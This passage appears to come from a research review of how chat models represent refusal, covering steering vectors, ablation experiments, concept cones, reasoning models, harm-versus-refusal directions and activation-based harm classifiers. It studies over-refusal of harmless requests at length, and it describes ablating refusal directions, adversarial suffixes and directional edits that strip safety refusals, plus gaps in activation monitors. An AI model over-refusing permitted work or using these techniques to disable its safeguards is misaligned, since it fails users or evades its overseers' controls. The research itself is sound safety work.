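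The two papers therefore mostly measure different things. Maskey and colleagues compare the means of groups of requests, while Ponkshe and colleagues compare the directions that dominate each group. Groups can share nearly all their dominant directions, because all requests involve grammar, topic and so on, and still differ in one small respect that controls refusal. Successful steering shows that some direction strongly affects refusal in a particular model at a particular layer. Ponkshe and colleagues say their claims are compatible with this, but they deny that such a direction represents safety alone or stays the same under further training. Their evidence supports this narrower claim much better than their statement that "safety alignment is not linearly separable", which an overlap score cannot establish.

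Their results don't support a single axis for helpfulness and harmlessness either. A quarter of the directions in a typical weight matrix is hundreds of directions, and two abilities can share that many without being the same quantity. But the results make it less likely that a developer could isolate everything safety training taught a model and protect or edit it without affecting other abilities.

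### Whether separation predicts successful steering

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested whether measurements of activations can predict which steering vectors will work. They used six chat models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 multiple-choice datasets covering personality traits, truthfulness and safety. For each dataset and layer, they computed a difference-in-means vector from half of the questions and steered with it on the other half. They measured steerability by how fast the model's preference for the desired answer grows as the steering strength increases.

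The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the squared distance between the means of two groups by the total variance within the groups. In the earlier difference-in-means example, the activations were (3, 5) and (5, 5) for the harmful requests and (0, 2) and (2, 0) for the harmless ones. The means are 5 apart, so the signal is 25. The variance is 1 in the harmful group and 2 in the harmless group, so the ratio is 25 / 3 ≈ 8.3. If the activations in each group were more scattered around the same means, the ratio would fall but the steering vector would stay the same.

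Across the six models, this ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.69 to 0.82, and on the safety datasets it was 0.77 to 0.90. Some of this may follow from how Bhattarai and Alhanai define the two quantities. They multiply the vector by the steering strength without normalizing it first, so a longer vector has more effect at the same strength, and the ratio also rises with the vector's length. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the average cosine between the vector and the individual differences it was computed from doesn't depend on length, and its correlation with steerability was still 0.63 to 0.82.

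A likelier explanation is that clean separation allows a more accurate estimate of the direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations with a known direction and varying amounts of interference. The computed vector tended to match the true direction more closely when the signal-to-noise ratio was higher (rank correlation 0.91). They caution that their results on real models are correlational, and that they tested only multiple-choice answers and did not check whether steering made free text less fluent.

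The ratio does not show whether wrongly refused requests lie on the harmful or the harmless side, which is the most important comparison for balancing refusal against over-refusal. It can show that harmful requests lie far from ordinary harmless ones, and so that a vector between them should change refusal reliably. But a vector with an excellent ratio could still make the model refuse the Python question. Predicting the trade-off would require measuring how well harmful requests are separated from the harmless ones that resemble them. The safety datasets here contain neither kind of request, only choices between safe and unsafe answers.

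### Requests in other languages

Separation also depends on the language of the request. According to *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), a refusal direction computed in one language works in others if the model refuses reliably in the first language. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested this on Qwen2.5 14B. The silhouette score for harmful and harmless requests was 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian and 0.046 in Bashkir, a Turkic language with about a million native speakers. Adding the English refusal vector reduced compliance with harmful requests from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but left it at 41% in Bashkir, down from 88%.

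A model can refuse unevenly across languages even when it represents harm similarly in each. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), the directions separating harmful from harmless requests in English and in Indic languages had a cosine similarity of 0.90 at layer 11, but they were nearly at right angles to the change in activations that accompanies refusal. Individual features can also affect both safety and language. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, switched off sparse autoencoder features associated with harmful replies while three models answered in Hindi. All three gave fewer harmful replies, but Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B often drifted out of Hindi, while Gemma 2 9B mostly stayed in it. In Llama and Qwen, the harm features pointed in directions much closer to those of the Hindi features than they did in Gemma.

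## Can one direction raise and lower refusal?

Researchers test whether a direction controls refusal by editing the model's activations. They add the direction during harmless requests to see whether it is enough to produce refusal, and remove it during harmful requests to see whether refusal depends on it.

A direction can cause refusal when added but fail to prevent it when removed. The earlier toy model refuses when a request's harm and alarm add up to more than 4. Adding 5 to the harm coordinate makes it refuse even the yoga request, but removing that coordinate leaves the Python question with a sum of 5, so the model still refuses it. Alarm passes both tests. Adding 5 to it also makes the model refuse the yoga request, and removing it lowers the sums for the car and Python requests to 4 and 0, so the model answers both. But alarm isn't the whole mechanism, because the unedited model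 refuses the car request only because of harm and alarm combined.

Researchers now routinely run this pair of tests. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses them as a preliminary check on directions for Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers differ on how much the tests prove. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, steering gives causal evidence but need not reveal the whole mechanism. Joad and colleagues, who compared eleven refusal directions, claim only that the tests show a direction is relevant to refusal.

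### The single-direction result

Arditi and colleagues ran both tests on 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They took harmful instructions from four public safety datasets and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. To choose a vector for each model, they ran both tests on the candidates with 32 more instructions of each kind and favoured vectors that had little other effect on the model's behaviour.

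Each model therefore has its own direction, chosen because it passed both tests on those instructions. Arditi and colleagues then tested the directions on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests that played no part in the selection. Without steering, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and typically answered the harmless ones. Ablating the direction reduced refusals and led to unsafe replies, while adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". This invented reason suggests that the direction represents some idea of danger as well as the decision to refuse. Arditi and colleagues accept that it could represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning.

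They also found signs that an unedited model uses the direction. Certain strings of apparently meaningless text stop Qwen 1.8B from refusing a harmful request when added after it. One such string reduced the activation along the refusal direction to about the level for harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. They tested only one model and one string that stops refusals.

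Removing the direction had little effect on general knowledge (MMLU), science questions (ARC) or school maths (GSM8K). The table shows the change in percentage points for the largest model in each family.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
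| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

The exception is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

Removing the direction worked much less well on Llama 2 with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, the edited 7B model complied with 79.9% without the prompt but only 22.6% with it. The edited Qwen 7B, whose default prompt is minimal, complied with 74.8% without its prompt and 79.2% with it. Arditi and colleagues doubt that the content of the prompts fully explains the difference. Whatever the cause, the Llama 2 result shows that the model's refusals don't always depend on this direction.

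### Cones of refusal directions

A model may have many directions that pass both tests. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for them in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They started from random directions and improved them by gradient descent, making many small changes to reduce an error. The error was high if a direction failed either test, or if removing it changed the replies to harmless requests.

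The new directions had fewer side effects than difference-in-means directions. Across seven models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the loss of accuracy on TruthfulQA was 40% smaller on average. On XSTest, models steered with the new directions also refused more harmful requests at any given over-refusal rate. Some of the trade-off in earlier experiments therefore came from the choice of direction.

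Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of refusal directions, which they call *concept cones*. A concept cone contains every direction that can be made by adding up a few basis vectors with weights of zero or more. If the basis vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between them. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.8, −0.6), which would need a negative weight. The definition excludes negative weights because subtracting a vector that strengthens refusal would weaken refusal.

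The toy model has a cone of this kind. After ablating almost any direction between the harm and alarm axes, the model refuses neither the car request nor the Python question. The exceptions are directions within about 10 degrees of the harm axis, where ablation leaves enough of the Python question's alarm that the model still refuses it.

In real models, Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions, testing each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. The weakest directions in a cone removed less refusal as the number of dimensions grew, and this decline was faster in smaller Qwen models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance fell considerably beyond four dimensions. The dimension of the largest cone therefore depends partly on how weak an effect one accepts, and it is not a count of separate mechanisms.

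The basis vectors of a cone are at right angles but not necessarily independent. Later layers compute new activations from earlier ones, so removing one direction early on can change how strongly another appears later. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this with a difference-in-means direction and a refusal direction at right angles to it. They therefore introduced a stricter condition, calling two directions *representationally independent* if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer considered.

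They found several refusal directions by training for this condition, and each still reduced refusal more than random directions did. Each new direction had a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together removed more refusal than ablating one, and ablating four or more removed more than ablating the difference-in-means direction.

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that refusal has several distinct mechanisms. The combined effect supports this, especially since ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain. However, two independent directions can still affect refusal through the same later step. In the toy model, harm and alarm are independent coordinates, but refusal depends on their sum. Training all the directions on the same target replies may also have made their effects more alike.

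### How many dimensions control needs

If refusal has several directions, steering with more of them might control it better. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) tests this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. It defines the *steering dimensionality* of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions that can reliably produce and suppress it. Whether the directions are added or ablated, control should improve with each dimension up to that number and then level off.

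Their score counts only coherent replies that show the intended change. If adding the direction makes a model refuse 45 of 50 harmless requests, but five of those refusals are gibberish, the score is 40 / 50 = 80%.

Wang and colleagues computed sets of one, two, three and five directions from 200 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. A single direction was enough to suppress refusal of harmful requests, and adding more hardly helped to produce refusal. By their definition, safety refusal has a steering dimensionality of one in both models.

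All three methods of extracting the directions worked on Qwen, but one of them, principal component analysis, did not work reliably on Llama. This method subtracts the average difference between harmful and harmless requests before it looks for directions. That average is the difference-in-means vector, so the method may have discarded the most useful direction.

Wang and colleagues got different results for what they call refusal in general contexts, where the model is instructed to refuse everything, even a request to compare nuclear fission with fusion. They computed directions for it from refusing and helpful replies to the same harmless questions, but even five directions did not control it reliably. On Llama, ablation was ineffective in all four test settings, which combined harmful or harmless requests with different instructions. On Qwen, ablation affected refusal but also made many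 replies incoherent. The directions for safety refusal did little to suppress general refusal either.

This is good evidence that one safety direction doesn't control every kind of refusal, but weaker evidence that general refusal needs more than five dimensions. The safety directions came from activations at the end of a request, while the general ones came from the end of a reply. By then, the activations may reflect what the model has written more than its decision to refuse. A model that refuses because of an instruction is also following that instruction, and ablating a refusal direction doesn't delete the instruction.

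The same explanation might apply to Llama 2 and its safety prompt. But in Wang and colleagues' two models, one direction still suppressed refusal of harmful requests when an instruction told the model to refuse them. Wang and colleagues tested only 50 requests per setting, so small differences between settings mean little.

### Why many directions can work one control

The results on cones and on steering dimensionality are compatible because many different edits can affect the same decision. In the toy model, steps along harm, alarm, or a mixture such as (0.6, 0.8) all raise the same sum. Any vector that raises the sum will cause refusal if it is strong enough. A larger step along one vector can achieve anything that adding a second would, so steering requires only one direction even though a cone of them can be used.

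A real model has far more dimensions, so many more directions can look unrelated. Suppose refusal depends on one direction in the model's activations, and two steering vectors each have a cosine of 0.4 with that direction but are otherwise unrelated. Their cosine with each other is only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they are nearly at right angles even though both affect refusal through the same direction.

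There is direct evidence that different refusal vectors work through largely the same connections inside a model. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) computed refusal vectors for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B using three methods, difference-in-means and two kinds of training. The cosines between these vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, they estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the change in the reply. About a tenth of the connections reproduced 85% of the steering effect. The sets of connections for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90%, and a set found with one vector also worked for the others. Random sets twice as large reproduced less than 10% of the effect.

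This makes it likely that the three vectors act through the same mechanism. However, Cheng and colleagues applied all three at the same layer and did not test the representationally independent directions of Wollschläger and colleagues, which would be a harder test of whether all refusal directions share a mechanism.

Directions that produce the same decision can still differ in what else they change. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals of unsafe requests with refusals of questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer. The two kinds of refusal have partly distinct directions, and adding either one generally made models refuse more requests that they would otherwise accept. The effect was strongest in Llama and weakest in Gemma. The stated reasons for refusing depended on which direction was added, so counting refusals alone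 would miss this difference.

Successful steering therefore cannot show what a direction represents. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from tests of five traits in two models. Adding components at right angles to a steering vector often made no detectable difference to behaviour. If several vectors produce the same behaviour, that behaviour cannot show which of them matches a concept the model uses.

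### Models that write out their reasoning

Most of these experiments used models that answer immediately. A reasoning model first works through the request in writing, in a *chain of thought*, and its final answer can depend on that text as well as on the activations from the request.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. When they kept the reasoning the model had written without steering, at most 39–43% of the refusals changed to compliance, depending on where they had extracted the direction. With no reasoning, 70% changed. The original reasoning therefore partly counteracted the steering.

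When the model wrote new reasoning under steering, 94% of the refusals changed. Keeping that reasoning but not steering the final answer still changed 48%. Yang and colleagues conclude that refusal depends jointly on the activations and the written reasoning, which fits all four results. But one direction can still have a very large effect when the reasoning is also written under steering, and much of that effect seems to come through the text.

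These experiments cover only one side of the paired test, since they don't show whether adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless requests. Steered reasoning tended to leave out ethical objections, but Yang and colleagues did not test whether removing those objections alone would change the answer, so the experiments also don't establish which parts of the reasoning affect it.

Reasoning models also make refusal harder to measure. In a hand-labelled sample of 50 replies, a search for stock phrases found only 36% of the model's refusals, while a safety classifier found 84%. A study that relied on the phrases would count many refusals as compliance and overstate how effective steering was.

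Evidence from a second model also suggests that written reasoning affects whether a model refuses. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) inserted arguments into the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Arguments that a request was harmful made the model refuse 7 of 7 harmless requests. Arguments for the opposite conclusion reversed 6 of 10 refusals of harmful requests, and 5 of 10 in a repeat. The samples are very small, but the decision to refuse was evidently not fixed before the reasoning began.

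For current reasoning models, a direction read at the end of the request therefore only partly predicts what the model will do. Researchers who steer such a model may underestimate the effect unless they let it write new reasoning. A safety monitor that checks only the activations before the reasoning starts could also miss a later change in the model's decision. It is unclear how far this applies to the largest systems, and outsiders can't easily find out because companies don't release the unaltered reasoning of proprietary models.

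### Why helpfulness is not the opposite of refusal

Even if one direction fully controls a model's refusals, steering against it need not make the model more helpful. The paired tests mostly sort replies into refusals and non-refusals, so a drop in refusals is by definition a rise in compliance, regardless of how good the answers are.

When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the largest models they tested, scores on general knowledge, science and maths changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, some up and some down. A model can therefore lose most of its refusals without becoming noticeably better or worse at these tasks. If the quality of answers lay along the same direction, removing it should have clearly changed the scores.

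The side effects of removing the refusal direction depend on the model. When Reblitz-Richardson removed it from OLMo-3 7B, the model's refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, while its accuracy at judging whether actions were right or wrong hardly changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing it reduced that accuracy from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The refusal direction in Llama thus seems to be entangled with moral judgement, which is distinct from both refusal and general capability.

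The harmless requests in the addition tests were also mostly easy to recognize as harmless, such as requests to discuss yoga. These tests show that a direction can produce refusal, but they don't measure how many questions about killing Python processes the model would wrongly refuse when steered strongly enough to decline to help empty a relative's savings account. Wollschläger and colleagues found on XSTest that two directions can both pass the paired tests and still give different trade-off curves.

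## Separating the judgement of harm from the decision to refuse

A model that declines to explain how to kill a Python process may have mistaken the question for a harmful one, or may have recognised it as harmless and refused anyway. The paired tests of the refusal direction can't distinguish these cases, because they measure only whether the model refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B for a judgement of harm distinct from the decision to refuse. They conclude that a model can decline a request it represents as harmless.

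### Two kinds of error at two tokens

A chat model receives each request inside a template, whose formatting tokens mark where the request ends and the reply begins. Activations at the last token of the request and at the last token before the reply can both reflect the whole request. When Zhao and colleagues left out the formatting tokens between these two positions, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2.

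This led them to suspect that the models register harm at the end of the request and form the refusal only at the formatting tokens. At each of the two tokens, they computed one mean activation for the harmful requests that a model refused and another for the harmless requests that it answered. Harm and refusal go together in these two groups, so the means can't show which property separates them. The model's errors can, because they are harmful requests that it answered and harmless requests that it refused. Zhao and colleagues used cosine similarity to find which mean the activations for these errors were closer to.

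| Error | At the last token of the request | At the last token before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | mostly near the refused harmful requests | near the answered harmless requests |
| Harmless request, refused | mostly near the answered harmless requests | near the refused harmful requests |

The errors therefore group by harmfulness at the end of the request and by outcome just before the reply. These groupings are averages over many requests, and in Llama 2 the grouping by outcome appears only in the later layers. Of the tokens Zhao and colleagues tried, the last token of the request was the only one where both kinds of error lay on the side of their true label in all three models.

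The grouping by harmfulness could partly reflect the source of the requests. The refused harmful requests came from two datasets that contain many commands, such as "create a tutorial". The wrongly refused requests were XSTest prompts, and the harmless group included other XSTest prompts that the model had answered. A question about how to "strangle options" in financial trading might lie near the harmless mean just because it resembles the other XSTest questions. But the source of the requests can't explain why the same requests move to the other group at the last token before the reply.

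Other evidence suggests that activations carry information about harm beyond the wording. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) uses a version of XSTest in which the harmful and harmless prompts match in surface wording. A classifier given only surface features was near chance, with an AUROC of 0.54. (AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one.) A probe on the activations of Falcon-Mamba 7B could still separate the two groups.

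### Two directions that both cause refusal

Zhao and colleagues then computed a difference-in-means vector at each token. Their "harmfulness direction" is the vector from the end of the request, and their "refusal direction" is the one from just before the reply. In Llama 2, the average cosine between the two was only about 0.1. For comparison, the refusal direction had an average cosine of 0.57 with the activations of requests the model refused and −0.14 with those of requests it answered.

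Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse 94% of them at layer 9, where it worked best, and the refusal direction made it refuse 100% at layer 11. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in Qwen2 and Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a signal of harm is sometimes not enough to make a model refuse.

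The low cosine is weak evidence that the two directions represent different things, because they come from largely the same requests and differ mainly in the token where they are read. In four models, Reblitz-Richardson found that activations just before the reply vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, far fewer than at tokens that carry content. A direction read at another token will probably lie mostly outside those dimensions, so Reblitz-Richardson expects a low cosine between content and decision directions. In the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, the harmfulness direction had a cosine of 0.16 with a refusal direction read later in the text, but 0.977 with one read at the same token from overlapping examples.

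The cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B the two directions were most closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly at right angles at layer 27. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction caused the most refusals at layer 9, close to where the two directions overlap most in Llama 3.1, so part of its effect may have come from the overlap. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* found the directions nearly at right angles at every layer of its multilingual model.

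### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues wanted better evidence than cosine similarity, so they designed a task in which a refusal and a judgement of harm lead to opposite answers. They described to the model what a user wants, such as the harmless request to kill the lights in a room, and then asked, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model should answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. "No" is a typical start to a refusal, but here it means that the request is safe.

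| Edit | Effect on the plain request | Effect on the answer about harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | the model helps | "No" |
| Add the harmfulness direction | pushes towards refusal | pushes towards "Certainly" |
| Add the refusal direction | pushes towards refusal | mostly stays at "No" |

The answers about harm come from Qwen2. Adding the harmfulness direction made the model start answering "Certainly", as it should if it now represented the request as harmful. When the refusal direction was added, the model generally still answered "No". This shows little by itself, because it already answered "No" without steering. But subtracting the refusal direction tended to produce "Certainly", so this direction does affect the answer, in the opposite way to the harmfulness direction.

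For harmful requests, the correct answer is "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not, even though it removes a signal that normally leads to refusal.

The opposite effects are stronger evidence of separation than a low cosine, because two nearly orthogonal directions can still act through the same later step. If both directions only raised a single quantity that made refusal more likely, raising it might favour "No" or "Certainly" in the inversion task, but it would favour the same answer whichever direction raised it. If the directions have the same effect on plain requests but opposite effects on questions about harm, at least two quantities must be involved. The harmfulness direction also can't just be promoting agreeable words such as "Certainly", since it makes the model refuse plain requests.

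However, Zhao and colleagues added the two vectors at different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question about harm. They added the refusal direction to all the input tokens, including the formatting tokens at the end, because it had almost no effect when they restricted it to the request. The opposite results could therefore come partly from where they added each vector. A stricter experiment would add both vectors at both sets of tokens and include random vectors of the same length.

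In a partial check, they computed directions between harmful and harmless requests at several tokens and added each one in the same place, before the question. The direction from the end of the request changed the judgement most in both Qwen2 and Llama 3. This supports the claim that harm is easiest to read at the end of the request, but it does not test whether the two directions have opposite effects when added in the same place.

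The task was also sensitive to wording. The small models sometimes ignored the question and answered the original request, so Zhao and colleagues adapted the wording to each model. Reblitz-Richardson later found that adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the judgements in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama result disappeared in a repeat that controlled the length of the vectors and included random directions. In that repeat, the harmfulness direction pushed replies towards "safe". The causal evidence is therefore stronger for Qwen than for Llama.

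### Harm features and refusal features

If harm and refusal are separate quantities, we still need to explain how one leads to the other. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they searched for a small set of features that strongly affected refusal. They treated the features that appeared in all seven sets (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) as refusal features, and those specific to certain categories, such as violence or drugs, as harm features.

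The researchers tested whether the harm features drive the refusal features by reversing the strengths of the harm features and measuring the refusal features at the formatting tokens, where these are most active. The refusal features weakened by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Changing random sets of a hundred times as many features weakened them by only 5% and 19%. The probability that the reply would begin with "I", as in "I cannot help", also fell.

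Yeo and colleagues also compared plainly worded harmful requests, which the models refused, with disguised versions that got the models to answer. In Llama, the refusal features were 40% weaker on the disguised requests but the harm features were only 10% weaker, so the harm signal was mostly intact when the model complied. In Gemma, the refusal features were 73% weaker and the harm features 49% weaker, so the separation was much less clear.

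The candidate features all had directions close to the refusal direction, so the search could not find a harm feature unrelated to refusal. The label "refusal" is also based on a feature appearing in every category, but a feature for harm in general would appear in every category too.

The results of Zhao and colleagues give some support to treating harm as specific and refusal as general. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for the category of hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the corresponding figure for the refusal directions was 0.89. In the inversion task, subtracting this category's harmfulness direction changed the judgement on all of its requests. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning changed the judgement on only 32% of them, and subtracting the direction averaged over all categories changed it on 52%.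 This model thus seems to represent different kinds of harm with different directions, but to represent refusal in much the same way whatever the reason for it.

Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Differentiated Directional Intervention*, also distinguish between detecting harm and executing a refusal, and report that editing the two separately overcomes refusal more often than well-known attacks do. This is weaker evidence that the model represents the two separately, because an edit with two parts can be more effective than an edit with one even if neither part has the meaning the researchers give it.

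### Using the harm signal as a classifier

A separate judgement of harm could help catch a model's errors, and Zhao and colleagues built a classifier called Latent Guard to do this. It compares the activation at the last token of the request with the mean activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. At each layer, it subtracts the cosine similarity with the harmless mean from the cosine similarity with the harmful mean, and it classes the request as harmful if the average difference across layers is positive. The table compares its accuracy on each model's own errors with that of Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to detect unsafe content.

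| Model | Wrongly refused, Latent Guard | Wrongly refused, Llama Guard 3 | Wrongly answered, Latent Guard | Wrongly answered, Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 84.4% | 93.9% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 50.0% | 59.3% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.6% | 50.0% | 54.6% | 59.4% |

Latent Guard classed most wrongly refused requests as harmless and did better on them than Llama Guard 3 for all three models. But the comparison favours Latent Guard, because the wrongly refused requests come from XSTest and the harmless examples it uses can include prompts from the same dataset.

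Latent Guard did worse on requests from other sources. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, Llama Guard 3 correctly classed 92.6% of the safe prompts and 47.2% of the unsafe ones. Latent Guard correctly classed 80.1% and 34.0% with Qwen2, and 83.5% and 31.7% with Llama 3. With Llama 2, it detected 72.7% of the unsafe prompts but also flagged nearly two thirds of the safe ones. On sexual content from an OpenAI moderation dataset, it detected only 21.5% with Qwen2 and 27.1% with Llama 3, compared with 92.4% for Llama Guard 3. Adding about 50 examples of such content raised both figures above 93%, but the test contained only unsafe texts, so it does not show how many safe ones Latent Guard would flag.

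Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested Latent Guard on 15 open models with 2,248 requests reworded to look more or less harmful than they were. Its median AUROC was 0.62, compared with 0.81 for Llama Guard 3. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs reached 0.75. The classifier had more training examples, but giving Latent Guard the same 2,000 examples of each kind raised its median only to 0.65. A linear probe trained on the same examples reached 0.81, so the activations contain more information than Latent Guard extracts.

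Latent Guard also failed to improve on the models' own refusals. Mishra and colleagues set its threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as each model refused. At that setting, it caught 23% of the harmful requests, while the models refused 32%.

### Newer models and better controls

A model can judge harm separately from deciding to refuse and still judge it inaccurately, so poor detection doesn't rule out a separate judgement. Zhao and colleagues studied three older models, released in 2023 and 2024, and the requests that a model wrongly refuses may simply look more alarming than those it answers. Mishra and colleagues addressed both problems by comparing models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Gemma 4, on requests that the models disagreed about.

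Suppose model A refuses only the first of two requests and model B refuses only the second. If both models had the same harm scores, with the first request scoring higher, the scores would match A's decisions and be the reverse of B's. The test adds these two results, which cancel to 0. If each model's score were higher for the request it refused, the test would give 1.

For Latent Guard's score, the median over pairs of models was 0.04 at the last token of the request and 0.23 at the last token before the reply. The median was 0.45 for the probability that a reply would open with a refusal, which reflects the decision directly. The split that Zhao and colleagues reported therefore holds in many newer models, although in roughly the first 40% of the layers, the last token before the reply carried as little information about the model's own decision as the last token of the request. The test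 would miss a plan to refuse that all the models shared. It also provides little evidence about models that reason before answering, because Mishra and colleagues switched off written reasoning in the Qwen3 8B and 32B models.

The judgement of harm was least separate from the decision to refuse on wrongly refused requests. For each of 15 models, Mishra and colleagues compared harmless requests that the other models refused equally often. In six models, the requests the model refused still had detectably higher harm scores than the ones it answered. Most of these six refuse many requests, and some of their over-refusal may come from misjudging how harmful a request is.

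Keyword scoring is a further problem. Zhao and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase, and Mishra and colleagues used the same list of phrases. An audit of 135 replies to harmful requests, all classed as answers using the list, found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others refused in different words or gave partial or sanitised answers. Many of the harmful requests counted as answered in the clustering test may therefore not have been failures. The results on wrongly refused requests are less affected, although OLMoE, one of the 15 models, often began its helpful answers with "As an AI", which is on the list, so those answers were counted as refusals.

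### Declining a request represented as harmless

The evidence is good enough to conclude that models sometimes refuse requests they have already represented as harmless. The Python question in the earlier toy model is an example, since alarm alone causes the refusal. A more accurate judgement of harm would not help with such requests, but changing how the model gets from the judgement to the refusal might.

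Other over-refusals occur because the model misjudges the request as harmful. Of the requests that Llama 3 wrongly refused, Latent Guard classified 21.5% as harmful. Reducing refusals only where the harm signal is low would not fix these cases, and it would let through harmful requests that the model fails to recognise.

Mishra and colleagues found some evidence that a harm signal could help with alarming wording. They changed a word or two in 236 harmless instructions to make them sound violent or criminal, and set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged as many of these as the model refused. Probes trained on 2,000 examples of each kind then caught 47 to 57 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the model refused. A classifier trained on the same examples without access to the activations gained only about 3 points. But at the same threshold, the linear probe at the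 end of the request flagged 59% of harmless requests written like attempts to get around refusals, while the models refused only 4% of them. Using this signal to decide when to refuse would therefore have replaced one kind of over-refusal with another.

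## Different refusal directions, similar trade-offs

Chat models decline many harmless requests. For example, a text-only model may decline to transcribe a recording, and a chat model may ask what an unclear question means instead of answering it. If each kind of refusal has its own direction, steering along one might raise the refusal rate with less over-refusal than steering along another. Joad and colleagues tested this with eleven directions in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. They conclude that all eleven act as one "control knob" for refusal and differ mainly in how they affect the wording of the model's refusals.

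### How far apart the directions are

Seven of the directions come from harmful or sensitive requests. Two use general collections of harmful requests from the datasets WildGuardMix and CoCoNot, four use categories from SorryBench (hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice), and one uses XSTest. The other four directions come from CoCoNot requests that a model can't properly fulfil, because they are incomplete, have no determinate answer, need an ability the model lacks (unsupported requests) or treat it as a person (humanizing requests). Joad and colleagues computed each direction as the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 requests it should decline and on 32 it should answer, measured just before the reply begins.

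In Gemma, the cosine between the refusal directions for two categories is typically 0.4 to 0.6. The lowest is −0.06, between incomplete requests and XSTest, and the highest is 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes. The average is 0.71 among the seven harm-related directions, 0.64 among the other four, and 0.42 between the two groups. Directions computed from different samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95, so the differences between categories are not sampling noise.

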